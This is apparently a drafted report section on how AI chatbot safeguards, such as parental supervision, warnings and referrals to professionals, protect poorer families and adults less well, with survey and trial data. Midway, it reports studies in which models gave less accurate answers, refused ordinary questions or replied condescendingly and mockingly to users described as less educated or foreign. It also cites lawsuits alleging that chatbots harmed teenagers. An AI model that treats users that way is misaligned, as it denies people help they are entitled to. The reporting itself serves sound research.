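A bigger problem is that parents with household incomes below £10,000 may not be typical of poorer parents. A full-time job at Britain's minimum wage pays more than twice that, so hardly any of these households can include a full-time worker. Some of the parents may be studying, between jobs or mistaken about their income, and their difficulties may be quite different from those of a mother who works nights in a warehouse. Lai reports that knowledge rises steadily with income, which suggests that the pattern isn't confined to the poorest households, but comparing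 the two extremes makes the gap look as large as possible.

The children's ages may also explain some of the gap. Internet Matters surveys parents of children aged 3 to 17, and a parent of a four-year-old has little reason to talk about chatbots with the child. Lai doesn't report adjusting for age, which would matter if parents in the lowest bracket have younger children on average.

The gap looks smaller in the United States. Pew surveyed parents and teenagers from the same families, which provides a useful check. The table compares what parents believed with what teenagers reported.

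| Household income | Parents who say their teen uses chatbots | Teens who say they use chatbots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 42% | 56% | 14 points |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 42% | 60% | 18 points |
| $75,000 or more | 54% | 66% | 12 points |

Teenagers in poorer households are less likely to use chatbots, and parents in every income bracket underestimate use by a similar amount. The first column alone therefore doesn't show that poorer parents are less aware of what their teenagers do. The margins of error are wide enough that the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. Because these figures are totals, they wouldn't show whether individual parents were wrong about their own child in either direction.

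A parent can also know that a child uses a chatbot without having heard of Character.ai or being able to tell a homework session from a conversation about self-harm. The British question about knowing "a lot" comes closer to measuring this understanding, but it relies on parents to judge their own knowledge, and confident parents may overrate theirs.

### Who talks to their children about AI

Whether poorer parents talk to their children less about AI depends on who answers the question. When Pew asked parents, 43% of those in the lowest bracket said they had ever talked with their teenager about using chatbots, compared with 50% in the middle and 56% in the highest. In Britain, Lai found that 43% of parents in the lowest bracket had spoken to their child about AI, compared with 72% in the highest. Only 11% of the lowest bracket had done so more than once, compared with 38% of the highest.

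Common Sense Media asked the children and got the opposite result. In the lowest income bracket, 60% said a parent or guardian had talked with them about how to use AI safely, compared with 58% in the middle bracket and 50% in the highest. The difference between the lowest and highest brackets was statistically significant. Across all brackets, 44% of children said they had not had such a talk.

Parents and children often remember conversations about AI differently. In Internet Matters' 2025 survey, 78% of children said their parents had spoken to them about AI, while only 57% of parents said they had. Parents of very young children account for some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Parents may also forget a remark that their child remembers as a warning.

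The surveys also asked different questions. Pew and Internet Matters asked about conversations of any kind, including enthusiastic ones, while Common Sense Media asked specifically about safety. Of the British parents in the highest bracket, 60% thought AI was a good thing, compared with 12% in the lowest, and better-off parents were more likely to have talked about what AI can do. Poorer parents may raise AI less often but be more likely to warn against it when they do. That would fit all three surveys, though none of them tested it.

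Schools don't clearly make up the difference. In Britain, 64% of children in households earning more than about £50,000 had spoken with their school or teachers about AI, compared with 48% in households earning £10,000 to £50,000. But in the American survey, 61% of those in the lowest income bracket said their school had discussed how to use AI safely, compared with 52% and 54% in the other two.

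Parents can also supervise by using parental controls. In an earlier British survey about online harm in general, Internet Matters (2023) found that parents of children who receive free school meals, which go mainly to low-income families, were less likely than other parents to respond to a harmful experience by talking about it (47% against 57%). They were more likely to respond by setting up parental controls (36% against 27%), but a parent has a strong reason to find the settings after something has gone wrong.

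Interviews could show how poorer families handle AI, but researchers have tended to interview better-off ones. In *Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 American families in which a parent and child shared a ChatGPT account. They described six styles of supervision, from parents who screened their child's use closely to parents who trusted the product's built-in limits. Nine of the families had incomes of at least $100,000, and only one reported less than $75,000. The parents had also chosen to share an account, so they were probably unusually interested in the technology.

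### Signs of trouble

The closest these surveys come to measuring harm is a question Common Sense Media asked 823 children who had used chatbots. It asked whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". Overall, 17% said yes, with 19% in the lowest income bracket, 17% in the middle and 13% in the highest. These figures suggest more trouble in poorer homes, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

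Of the children who had seen something unsuitable, 33% told a trusted adult the last time it happened, 53% did not, and the rest preferred not to say. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on a parent stepping in, whatever the family's income, because even a parent with free time and a thorough knowledge of chatbots can't respond to something they never hear about.

Common Sense Media also asked about three signs of dependence on AI: whether children would find it hard to go a month without it, had difficulty with homework without it, or sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Among children who used AI, 34% in the lowest income bracket, 30% in the middle and 22% in the highest had at least one sign. The gap between the lowest and highest brackets is too large to be due to chance, but three survey questions can't diagnose dependence.

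Part of that gap may follow from what children use AI for. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 25% felt that it sometimes understood them better than most people, compared with 3% of AI users who hadn't. Poorer children are more likely to discuss their feelings with AI, so more of them will show this sign of dependence even if they are no more prone to it than other children. The causation could also run the other way, with children turning to AI because they already feel misunderstood.

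A child's own circumstances may matter more than household income. Internet Matters classes children as vulnerable if they receive special educational support or have a physical or mental health condition that needs professional help. Half of the vulnerable children who used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all child users. They were also more likely to use chatbots because they had nobody else to speak to (23%, compared with 12% of all child users) and to have no concerns about following a chatbot's advice (50%, compared with 40%).

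These children probably have a higher hazard in the risk model, and they live in rich homes as well as poor ones. A wealthy family with an isolated child may therefore have more to worry about than a poor family whose children have many friends. Internet Matters didn't publish these figures by income, so we can't tell from them whether poverty adds to the danger.

### What the lawsuits can show

The best-known allegations of serious harm come from lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Besides the Californian couple who sued OpenAI in 2025, a mother in Florida sued the company behind Character.ai in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. By the families' accounts, the parents in both cases learned what their sons had been telling the chatbots only after the deaths. The Florida boy's parents had noticed that something was wrong, found him a therapist and taken away his phone. A complaint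 gives only one side's account, and a death rarely has a single cause. But if the Florida family's account is right, attentive parents can respond to a child's distress without knowing how a chatbot is involved.

Lawsuits over children's deaths are useful evidence about the limits of supervision, but poor evidence about which families are most at risk. Before a family can sue, somebody has to connect the death with a chatbot, which usually means unlocking the child's phone or computer and reading the conversations. The parents then need a lawyer, and must be willing to let strangers read about what happened to their family. Some lawyers charge nothing unless they win, which removes part of the financial barrier. But parents who never discover the conversations can't sue, whatever their income, and the parents who know least about AI are probably the least likely to look.

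Lawsuits also over-represent the most extreme harms. The family of a girl whose eating disorder got a little worse, or of a boy who stopped seeing his friends, is unlikely to sue. A handful of cases among millions of teenage users can't show how common any harm is, let alone how that varies with income.

A British MP told Parliament about a constituent whose 12-year-old son had allegedly been groomed by a chatbot, according to Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go-to for millions of children*. Writing to an MP is free, so more families may be able to raise a case this way than in court, but a parent still has to find out what happened first.

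### What the differences could mean for risk

Applying the risk model to the survey figures gives a rough comparison. The table keeps the invented example of a parental control that 40% of better-resourced families and 10% of lower-resourced families use. Instead of assuming equal exposure, it uses the ratio of the survey figures for the lowest income bracket to those for the highest.

| What counts as exposure | Lowest bracket relative to highest | Risk left in lowest bracket (highest = 0.80) |
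|---|---|---|
| Using ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Using any chatbot | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Discussing feelings with AI | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| Using Character.ai | 2.14 | 2.04 |

Children in the poorer group are slightly safer from dangers that come with any use of ChatGPT, even though far fewer of their parents use the control. But they face about twice the richer group's risk from the dangers of confiding in AI, and most of that difference would remain if parents in both groups used the control at the same rate. The share of children who have ever done something is a crude measure of exposure, so the true ratios could be higher or lower, but which group is at greater risk clearly depends on the kind of harm.

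The surveys directly measured differences in products, personal uses and, in Britain, what parents say they know. The claim that poorer children come to more harm because their parents know less is still an inference, because none of the surveys compared whether children with better-informed parents come to less harm from the same kind of use. The link is plausible where a parent would recognise a companion app and ask about it, but weaker for anything that happens in a conversation the child never mentions.

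Pew could test part of this with data it already has. It surveyed a parent and a teenager from each family, so it could count how many parents in each income bracket were wrong about their own child and check whether those teenagers used chatbots differently from teenagers whose parents were right. Its published tables give only the totals.

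## What happens when adults must check AI for themselves?

Usually nobody supervises an adult's conversation with a chatbot. The company tries to make the answers accurate and leaves users to catch the remaining errors. It warns them that the AI can make mistakes, and advises them to check important information and consider asking a professional about health, law or money. These safeguards all depend on supervision, but here the person at risk has to provide it.

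Suppose a tenant receives a notice to leave her flat and asks a chatbot how long she has. To act on the chatbot's warning to verify answers or consult a professional, she first has to suspect that this particular answer might be wrong. The warning doesn't help her do that, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike. To verify the answer, she needs a free hour to find and understand her state's housing law. To consult a professional, she needs a lawyer she can afford who will see her before the deadline. A tenant who works in a law office might do all this in a morning.

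The errors that reach a user's decisions depend on two things:

errors that get through = error rate × (1 − share of errors the user catches)

If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, a user who catches half the errors acts on a wrong answer 5% of the time. A user who catches one error in ten does so 9% of the time. If the chatbot also gives the second user worse answers, with 12% of them wrong, the figure rises to 10.8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters how well people check and whether everyone gets equally good answers.

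### Do warnings change what people do?

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews experiments on warnings and other cues, and sorts them by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. A warning can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another, and scepticism alone does not protect users. A man may doubt what a chatbot tells him about his chest pain and still act on it because he has nothing else to go on. One experiment in the review tested the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning on medical students, who, unlike most users, can check a diagnosis against their own training.

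A small experiment in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that making a disclaimer more prominent had no significant effect. The 52 participants each read about ten short paragraphs on finance, health or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in ordinary type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.40 for bold disclaimers and 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer.

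The second figure casts doubt on the measure, because there was no disclaimer to influence participants in that case. They may have been thinking of the disclaimers on other paragraphs. Most participants had a master's degree, so the experiment can't show how people with less education respond.

Many people may not feel they need to check. In a June 2026 poll, KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found that most people who used AI or social media for health information were confident they could tell true from false. Few tried to verify what they read.

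Teaching people when to be careful might work better than a warning. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) tested brief lessons on Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. The 191 people who watched an animation rated their intention to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems at 2.42 out of 5, and the 203 who saw a set of images rated theirs at 2.69. This difference in stated intentions is small and may not carry over to what people do when someone is ill. Caution is also not always an improvement, because a person who stops asking ChatGPT and can't afford a doctor may end up asking no one.

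### Does everyone get equally good answers?

The best-known evidence that chatbots give some people worse answers comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave three AI models 1,000 school-level science questions and 817 questions designed to expose common misconceptions. Each question was multiple-choice and was preceded by a short biography of the person asking.

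In one version of the test, the biographies differed in education and country but had the same hobbies and very similar language. The table shows the share of science questions that each model answered correctly. Refusals counted as incorrect.

| Biography of the person asking | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
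| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude Opus did slightly worse for the less educated American and much worse for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences here, but with another set of biographies it scored two or three percentage points lower on science questions for less educated users. Llama 3 did worse with any biography than with none, and worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so its results look more like general confusion than prejudice against people with little schooling.

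Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a user biography. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. It declined to tell a fictional Russian villager when ovulation occurs, although it answered the same question for other users.

However, the biographies were caricatures. The villager, Alexei, introduces himself in broken English and lists fishing, folk music and old cars before asking about science. In some replies, the model appears to have taken the biography as a role to play. Asked about inflation, it answered, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Real users rarely begin this way, though chatbots that remember past conversations may gather similar details over time.

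*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found smaller gaps in accuracy between advanced and basic readers in a later model. The study placed a one-sentence description of the user before factual questions and told the models to answer objectively. On biomedical research questions, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 41% of the time for users described as advanced readers and 31% for those described as reading at the most basic level. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 52% and 51% of the time, though a gap remained on very hard science questions, at 54% and 49%. The results for basic readers may not apply well to adults with little schooling, since the paper's example of a basic reader is a young student.

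The same experiment suggests that users gain little by telling the model they check everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 32% of a set of short factual questions correctly when it had no description of the user, 16% when the user was described as sceptical, and 15% when the user was described as believing anything.

All the Claude models in these two experiments date from 2024, and AI has improved a lot since. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) ran the closest test on newer models in *Lost in Translation*. They took real Chinese-language requests for help with writing and had an AI translate each into English at several levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 models whose weights are public, and another AI scored the answers.

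Less fluent requests got worse answers. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but they tended to match poor organisation and a limited vocabulary. Each one-point improvement on a four-point measure of fluency, such as spelling and punctuation, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Going from the bottom to the top of one measure would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points, compared with about 0.21 from making a model ten times larger.

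"Content", meaning how fully the request developed its ideas, was one of the measures that mattered most. A vague request gives a model less to work with in any language, so part of this effect may have little to do with English. The test also stopped at the first answer, whereas a real user can ask again, which takes time but costs less than hiring a lawyer.

People with limited English can often write in their own language. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. Accuracy differed by at most 2.5 percentage points between the languages, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But each model answered between 14% and 20% of the questions correctly in only one language. An easy check for a bilingual user would be to ask in both languages and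 be suspicious if the answers disagree.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an evaluation across 83 languages that found substantially lower performance in those with few digital resources. Persian has far more written material online than many languages, so a Persian-speaking engineer and a speaker of a small regional language may have very different experiences with the same chatbot.

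Differences in tone are harder to judge than differences in accuracy. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that four models gave simpler explanations to students whose profiles mentioned a low income. With one model, the gap for Indian students was 0.43 of a school grade on one set of questions. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that answers to low-status users contained more hedging and that an AI judge rated them as less helpful. A user's income should not affect how simple or hedged an answer is, though simple language may be what the user needs and hedging is appropriate when an answer is uncertain.

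These experiments show that a description of the user can change a model's answer, and that the effect on accuracy varies greatly between models. They don't show how often real adults with less education get wrong answers from the chatbots they use now. The evidence that less fluent English leads to worse answers is more recent and covers many more models, but it concerns writing tasks, where a worse answer is usually a clumsily written letter.

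### Who can take the advice to see a professional?

Advice to see a doctor is of little use to people who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't see one. In KFF's March 2026 poll of 1,343 US adults, 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, compared with 19% of all users. 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental-health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults.

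Income made an even larger difference in a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

KFF found that 58% of people who asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who asked about their mental health. KFF didn't publish these figures by income, but it did by age. Of all adults aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had done so without following up, so nearly six in ten of the young adults who asked didn't follow up. Young adults are more likely to be uninsured and to have low incomes, but they are also healthier, and many health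 questions don't need a doctor.

Users have to work out which medical problems need urgent care, and chatbots can get this wrong. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five models judged the urgency of medical cases. They were right 64% of the time when they had to answer in a rigid format and 70% when the questions resembled ordinary messages. Newer models may do better. A chatbot that wrongly sends an uninsured woman to the emergency room could leave her with a bill she spends years paying off, while one that wrongly tells her to stay at home could leave a serious condition untreated.

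### When is imperfect advice better than none?

People without a doctor or lawyer may have the most to gain from a chatbot, even one that makes mistakes. For them, it should be compared with what they would otherwise do, which may be to guess, ask a cousin or wait.

Suppose two women each have to decide whether a symptom needs treatment today. One can phone her doctor and makes the right decision 90% of the time. The other has no doctor and is right 50% of the time. A chatbot is right 75% of the time, and neither woman can tell when it is wrong. If the first still phones her doctor, the chatbot changes nothing for her. If the second follows the chatbot, she is right 75% of the time, and the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 15. Even if the chatbot were right only 65% of the time for her, she would be better off with it.

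She would still make more mistakes than the first woman, and the advice to consult a professional would protect only the woman who has one. So poorer adults could benefit most from AI even though its safeguards protect them least. The benefit also disappears if the chatbot replaces something better. A woman who could have seen a doctor but trusts the chatbot instead falls from 90% to 75%.

Both kinds of substitution seem to happen. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary. Raynes and Maese don't report how the figure varies by income. Among those who had used AI for health information, 46% felt more confident talking to a provider, and 22% said it had helped them identify problems earlier. But 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was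 unsafe. Users can only report the dangers they noticed, so the true share could be higher.

A Chinese trial offers some support for the optimistic view. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical chatbot on 2,113 people in 11 provinces, 59% of them in rural areas. Patients and health workers helped design the chatbot for people with limited literacy and poor internet connections. Everyone used it, but a randomly chosen half first had access to short video lessons on how to talk to it.

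The lessons improved people's awareness of their own health needs, which raters who read the conversations scored at 2.95 on average with the lessons and 2.34 without. People rated their own awareness almost the same, at 3.79 with the lessons and 3.72 without. Those who hadn't had the lessons understood less but felt almost as well informed, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on users to notice what they don't know.

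The lessons helped people over 40 more than younger people. They made both rural and urban participants better at using the chatbot, but urban participants, who probably had better access to care already, gained more (0.73, against 0.53 for rural participants).

Li and colleagues also compared the chatbot with ordinary care, using 110 recorded conversations from clinics. Raters scored diagnostic quality at 4.13 for the chatbot with lessons and 2.86 for the clinics. The difference is large, but this comparison was not randomised. Scores based on transcripts also favour a chatbot that asks and explains a lot. In 39% of the clinic conversations, the clinician physically examined the patient, for example by listening to their chest, and a transcript captures little of what an examination reveals. The trial didn't follow patients to see whether they got better.

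The researchers wanted a group that received ordinary care, but there were too few doctors, and many were reluctant to let anyone record them. A chatbot is therefore hardest to test against a doctor in the places where it might help most.

A trial could settle the question by recruiting adults with and without ready access to a professional and randomly giving some of them a chatbot with the usual warnings. The rest would use whatever they normally use. Researchers would follow participants' real problems for several months and record whether they made the right decision, what it cost them and whether they came to harm. If the chatbot improved decisions more among people without a professional, the optimists would be right about who gains. The errors remaining among people with and without a professional would show who still bears more risk. A third group would get a chatbot that checked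 its own answers and connected urgent cases to a free nurse or legal adviser. Comparing its results with those of the ordinary chatbot would show how much of that risk comes from leaving the checking to users.

Such a trial would need about 780 people, split into two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point improvement in correct decisions, assuming half of them would otherwise decide correctly. It would need about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting that the improvement is 10 points larger for people without a professional than for people with one. The Chinese trial shows that recruiting on nearly that scale is possible, and a US or British version could enrol people already on a waiting list, so nobody would have to give up a doctor to take part.

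---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I left out the medical trial by Bean and colleagues that the brief asks for. According to the researcher's note, the tool blocked the preprint as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere. I didn't use the supplied journal copy either, because it is the same study. If you clear the study for use, it belongs under "When is imperfect advice better than none?".

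## Who uses parental controls on social media, and do they protect children?

Social media companies have offered parental controls for longer than chatbot companies, and lawsuits have forced several of them to disclose how many families use the tools. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published comparable figures for ChatGPT, so Instagram and its competitors are the best evidence of what happens when a company builds supervision tools and leaves families to find them. Hardly any families use the controls inside the apps. Many more supervise in other ways, but researchers have a much harder time establishing whether this supervision protects children.

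### How many families use the companies' tools

*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compiles figures on Meta and TikTok from US court documents for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre. *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis* (2025) gives a figure for Snapchat. Christakis is a paediatrician and an expert witness for the people suing the companies.

| Safeguard | Who turns it on | Share using it | Date |
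|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision on Instagram | Parent and teenager | 0.38% of young US users | 24 March 2025 |
| Supervision on Facebook | Parent and teenager | 0.15% of minors | Not given |
| Family Center on Snapchat | Parent and teenager | 0.33% of young users | About June 2023 |
| Break reminder on Instagram | Teenager | 0.4% of teenagers | When it was optional |
| Screen-time breaks on TikTok | User | 1.4% to 1.5% of all users | January 2024 to January 2025 |

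According to an internal Instagram presentation, 1.5 million American teenagers made up 11.7% of Instagram's teenage users, which implies a total of about 12.8 million. If that total still held in 2025, about 49,000 teenagers had a parent supervising them through the app.

The plaintiffs, who had an incentive to choose unflattering figures, made these public in their filings. According to Chapman and Steinberg, the defendants object that they have not had a full opportunity to present other evidence or their own interpretation of the data. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of cherry-picking quotations and taking conversations out of context. Ortutay's *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also complained of selective attention when a lawyer for Colorado pressed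 him about the break reminder in court in August 2026. He objected to the focus on a single feature when Instagram had launched many.

Meta supplied the 0.38% figure in a written answer to the plaintiffs' questions, so it is hard to dismiss as cherry-picking. But it may be out of date, and Instagram's director of product design told the court he didn't know whether use of the app's safety tools had risen since. The Facebook and break-reminder figures come from the plaintiffs' account of internal documents, so it is less clear exactly whom they cover.

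Chapman and Steinberg also quote a much lower figure, 0.0038%, for the share of Instagram users who had adopted parental controls by March 2025. This may be the 0.38% figure written as a proportion, 0.0038, with a percentage sign added by mistake.

Few people seem to have used the supervision tools on Meta's virtual-reality headsets either. Sattizahn (2025), who had researched young people's safety in virtual reality at Meta, told the US Senate in written answers that the company's data showed people overwhelmingly did not use them.

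### Why surveys find far more supervision

Parents report much higher use of controls in surveys. Christakis cites a telephone survey of 2,000 American parents of children aged 5 to 18, in which 90% said they used some kind of technology to manage their children's internet activity. Smith Micro, which sells such technology, published the survey. In 2014–15, Pew Research Center found that 39% of parents of teenagers used parental controls to block, filter or monitor what their teenager did online, which is still about a hundred times the figure for Instagram.

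Most of the difference probably comes from what each figure counts. Parents who lock apps through a phone's own settings or turn on a broadband provider's filter would say yes to a survey about parental controls, but they would not appear in Meta's figure. A parent of a six-year-old could also say yes, whereas Meta's figure covers Instagram, which is meant for people aged 13 and over. Some parents may also exaggerate because they are reluctant to tell an interviewer that they don't know what their child does online.

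Surveys of approval measure use even less directly. In a survey for Meta, Ipsos (2025) found that 94% of American parents of teenagers considered Instagram's Teen Accounts helpful. These accounts apply protections by default, so a parent can approve of them without ever having opened Instagram.

It would therefore be wrong to conclude that more than 99% of teenagers on Instagram had no supervision. For some purposes, a control on the phone works as well as one in the app, or better, because a single bedtime setting can cover every app. But Christakis points out that outside software shows parents little or nothing of what happens inside an app, such as sexual messages or attempts at grooming. The same limit would apply to chatbots, so a phone setting that blocks ChatGPT at 10 p.m. could not alert parents if their teenager mentioned suicide to the chatbot.

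### Why so few families turned them on

Many teenagers had never heard of the tools. Meta's staff wrote in internal documents shown to the jury that 33% of teenagers were aware of Instagram's break reminder and 44% were aware of Quiet Time, another of its tools (MLex, 2026). But lack of awareness can't fully explain the low use. If a third of teenagers knew about the reminder and 0.4% used it, only about one in eighty of those who knew had turned it on. The two figures may come from different dates, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Teenagers who enjoy scrolling also have little reason to turn on a reminder to take a break.

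Parents have more reason to act, but they also have more to learn. TikTok's researchers found that people had trouble finding its main parental control and often looked in the wrong place. YouTube's controls varied with the child's age, the version of YouTube and the make of phone. Google's Family Link could limit screen time only on Android devices and Chromebooks, although the company knew that about 65% of YouTube's American users used Apple's operating system. A parent with an Android phone whose child had a second-hand iPhone could follow the instructions correctly and still get only part of the protection.

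From 2017, Snapchat's sign-up screen defaulted to a birth date exactly 18 years earlier, so a 12-year-old who pressed "Continue" without changing it was registered as an adult. Family Center, the parental controls Snapchat introduced in 2022, worked only for accounts with a listed age under 18. According to Christakis, when a parent's request failed because the child's account had an adult age, Snapchat didn't give that as the reason, so the parent had to guess.

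Some of these obstacles followed from business decisions. Meta's staff wrote in 2023 that the company mostly relied on tools people had to turn on themselves, "to minimize harm to the ecosystem", and that this had been ineffective at reducing problematic use. George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Instagram, testified that his team had asked for the break reminder to be on by default for younger teenagers. Ortutay reports that the team didn't get approval because of the likely effect on how much people used the app. Instagram made the reminder a default for teenagers after it introduced Teen Accounts in 2024. Instagram's product design director gave a more favourable account of the period, testifying that internal discussions in 2023 had led to Teen Accounts.

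In 2009 Jeff Rothschild, one of Facebook's founding engineers, suggested to Mark Zuckerberg that a child could give a parent some control over the account. Rothschild thought supervision would work at scale only if the main responsibility for it moved from Facebook to parents. Parental controls reached Instagram in 2022 and Facebook in 2023. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, another former Meta employee, testified that such controls could only supplement other protections, because there was no evidence that every child had an engaged, knowledgeable parent with plenty of time.

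Low uptake is therefore weak evidence about how much parents care. It also doesn't prove that parental controls must fail, because a company that wanted families to use them could advertise them, put them in one place and let parents set them up in a minute.

### Do poorer parents use controls less?

The companies' figures in the court documents are not broken down by income, but this hardly affects the answer for the tools inside the apps. In the extreme case, if every supervised teenager on Instagram came from the richest quarter of families, uptake in that quarter would be 1.52%. If supervision prevented half of the harm, risk would fall by about 0.8% in the richest quarter and would not change in the rest.

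Differences between richer and poorer families could matter much more for household rules and phone controls, which are much more widely used than parental controls on social media. The evidence is mixed on whether richer parents supervise more. In Internet Matters' 2023 survey, for instance, poorer parents were more likely than richer ones to set up parental controls after a harmful experience.

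Digital skill may explain more than income does. *Maximizing Opportunities and Minimizing Risks for Children Online* (Livingstone, Ólafsson and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 6,400 parents of 6- to 14-year-olds in eight European countries. Parents tended to favour restriction when they or their child had weaker digital skills. When skills were stronger, they tended towards "enabling" mediation, which combines encouragement and conversation with safety measures. Restriction was associated with fewer online risks and opportunities, and enabling mediation with more of both.

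This result is evidence against the claim that children are worse protected when their parents know less about technology. A grandmother who has never heard of Family Center can still ban phones upstairs, and her rule covers every app, including those she doesn't know about. However, her grandchild may miss benefits that other children get from the internet, such as help with coursework or friends who share an unusual hobby.

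However, the survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show that restriction caused the lower risk. Children who rarely go online run into less trouble there whatever their parents do. The survey also covered only children up to 14, and a rule that works on a nine-year-old may not work on a 16-year-old who pays for her own phone.

*Parental Media Literacy*, research for the UK government, helps explain why families with similar incomes can differ in their use of parental controls. It found that use depends on whether parents know about the controls, how confident they are with technology, and whether they think the controls work. Contact from schools, earlier bad experiences and the child's age also matter. Parents of older children rely more on talking and less on controls, and parents weigh protection against a child's growing need for independence. A well-off father who thinks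 a 15-year-old deserves privacy may therefore use fewer controls than a poorer father who doesn't.

Income matters more directly when the protection costs money. Christakis argues that platforms have a particular duty to parents who lack the money or technical knowledge to use outside software. A subscription that covers several children's phones is harder to afford on a low income, and families may cancel it when money is short. Free controls on the phone or in the app avoid that cost.

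A household rule needs somebody with authority at home to enforce it, while a software setting needs somebody with enough skill to switch it on once. Meta's internal research found that teenagers' weekday use of Instagram peaked between 9 p.m. and midnight. A mother who leaves for work at 8 p.m. can make a rule for those hours but can't see whether her son follows it, so she would gain more from an automatic cut-off than a parent at home would. These surveys don't show how often parents like her find the setting.

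### Meta's study of parents and compulsive use

Meta has studied whether parental supervision works. In Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. Meta didn't publish the study, but it became public in early 2026 when lawyers used it in two trials against the company.

The fullest account is the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*, a report on the trial in New Mexico. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, told the jury that one in three of the teenagers studied reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms. The researchers found no link between parental monitoring and teenagers' attention to social media or their ability to regulate it. Teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents who tried to supervise them. Teenagers with trauma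 in their lives were more likely to report problematic use.

In the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer gave the jury much the same summary, saying that parental supervision and controls made little impact and that children who had been through "adverse events" such as trauma and stress were especially vulnerable to addiction (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Google lawyer on YouTube*).

Both accounts come from the side suing Meta. New Mexico was paying Lembke $1,000 an hour to testify, and Meta's lawyers had only begun their cross-examination when the newspaper's report appeared. *Beyond the Headlines*, which Meta published shortly before the trials, doesn't mention MYST. Meta argues there that a teenager's mental health has many causes, including family dynamics and socio-economic difficulties. In the Los Angeles trial, its lawyer told jurors that scientists disagree about whether social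 media addiction exists. Neither argument contradicts the finding about stress, which fits Meta's defence.

MYST was a survey, so it can't show what would have happened to the same teenagers without supervision. Parents often step in because something is already wrong, which can make useful supervision look ineffective. The table shows how this could happen, using invented numbers for 2,000 teenagers.

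| | Compulsive use, supervised | Compulsive use, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers prone to compulsive use | 144 of 360 (40%) | 144 of 240 (60%) |
| Other teenagers | 42 of 420 (10%) | 147 of 980 (15%) |
| All teenagers | 186 of 780 (24%) | 291 of 1,220 (24%) |

In this example, supervision cuts compulsive use by a third, both among teenagers who are prone to it and among the rest. Yet supervised and unsupervised teenagers have the same overall rate, because parents supervise 60% of the prone group and only 30% of the others. A researcher who saw only the overall rates would conclude that supervision did nothing.

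The obvious explanation, that supervision doesn't help much, could also be correct. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how heavily each teenager used the platforms before the parents stepped in, and whether that use then fell. Newspaper accounts of the testimony include no such comparison.

MYST also can't have been a useful test of Instagram's own supervision tool. If its sample was typical and uptake was about 0.38%, roughly four of the 1,000 teenagers would have been enrolled. The parents must mostly have supervised in other ways, such as asking questions, checking phones and setting rules. The result is a reason to doubt those methods, at least for stopping compulsive use. A parent who checks her child's messages may still notice a stranger who wants to meet, even if she can't get the child to put the phone down.

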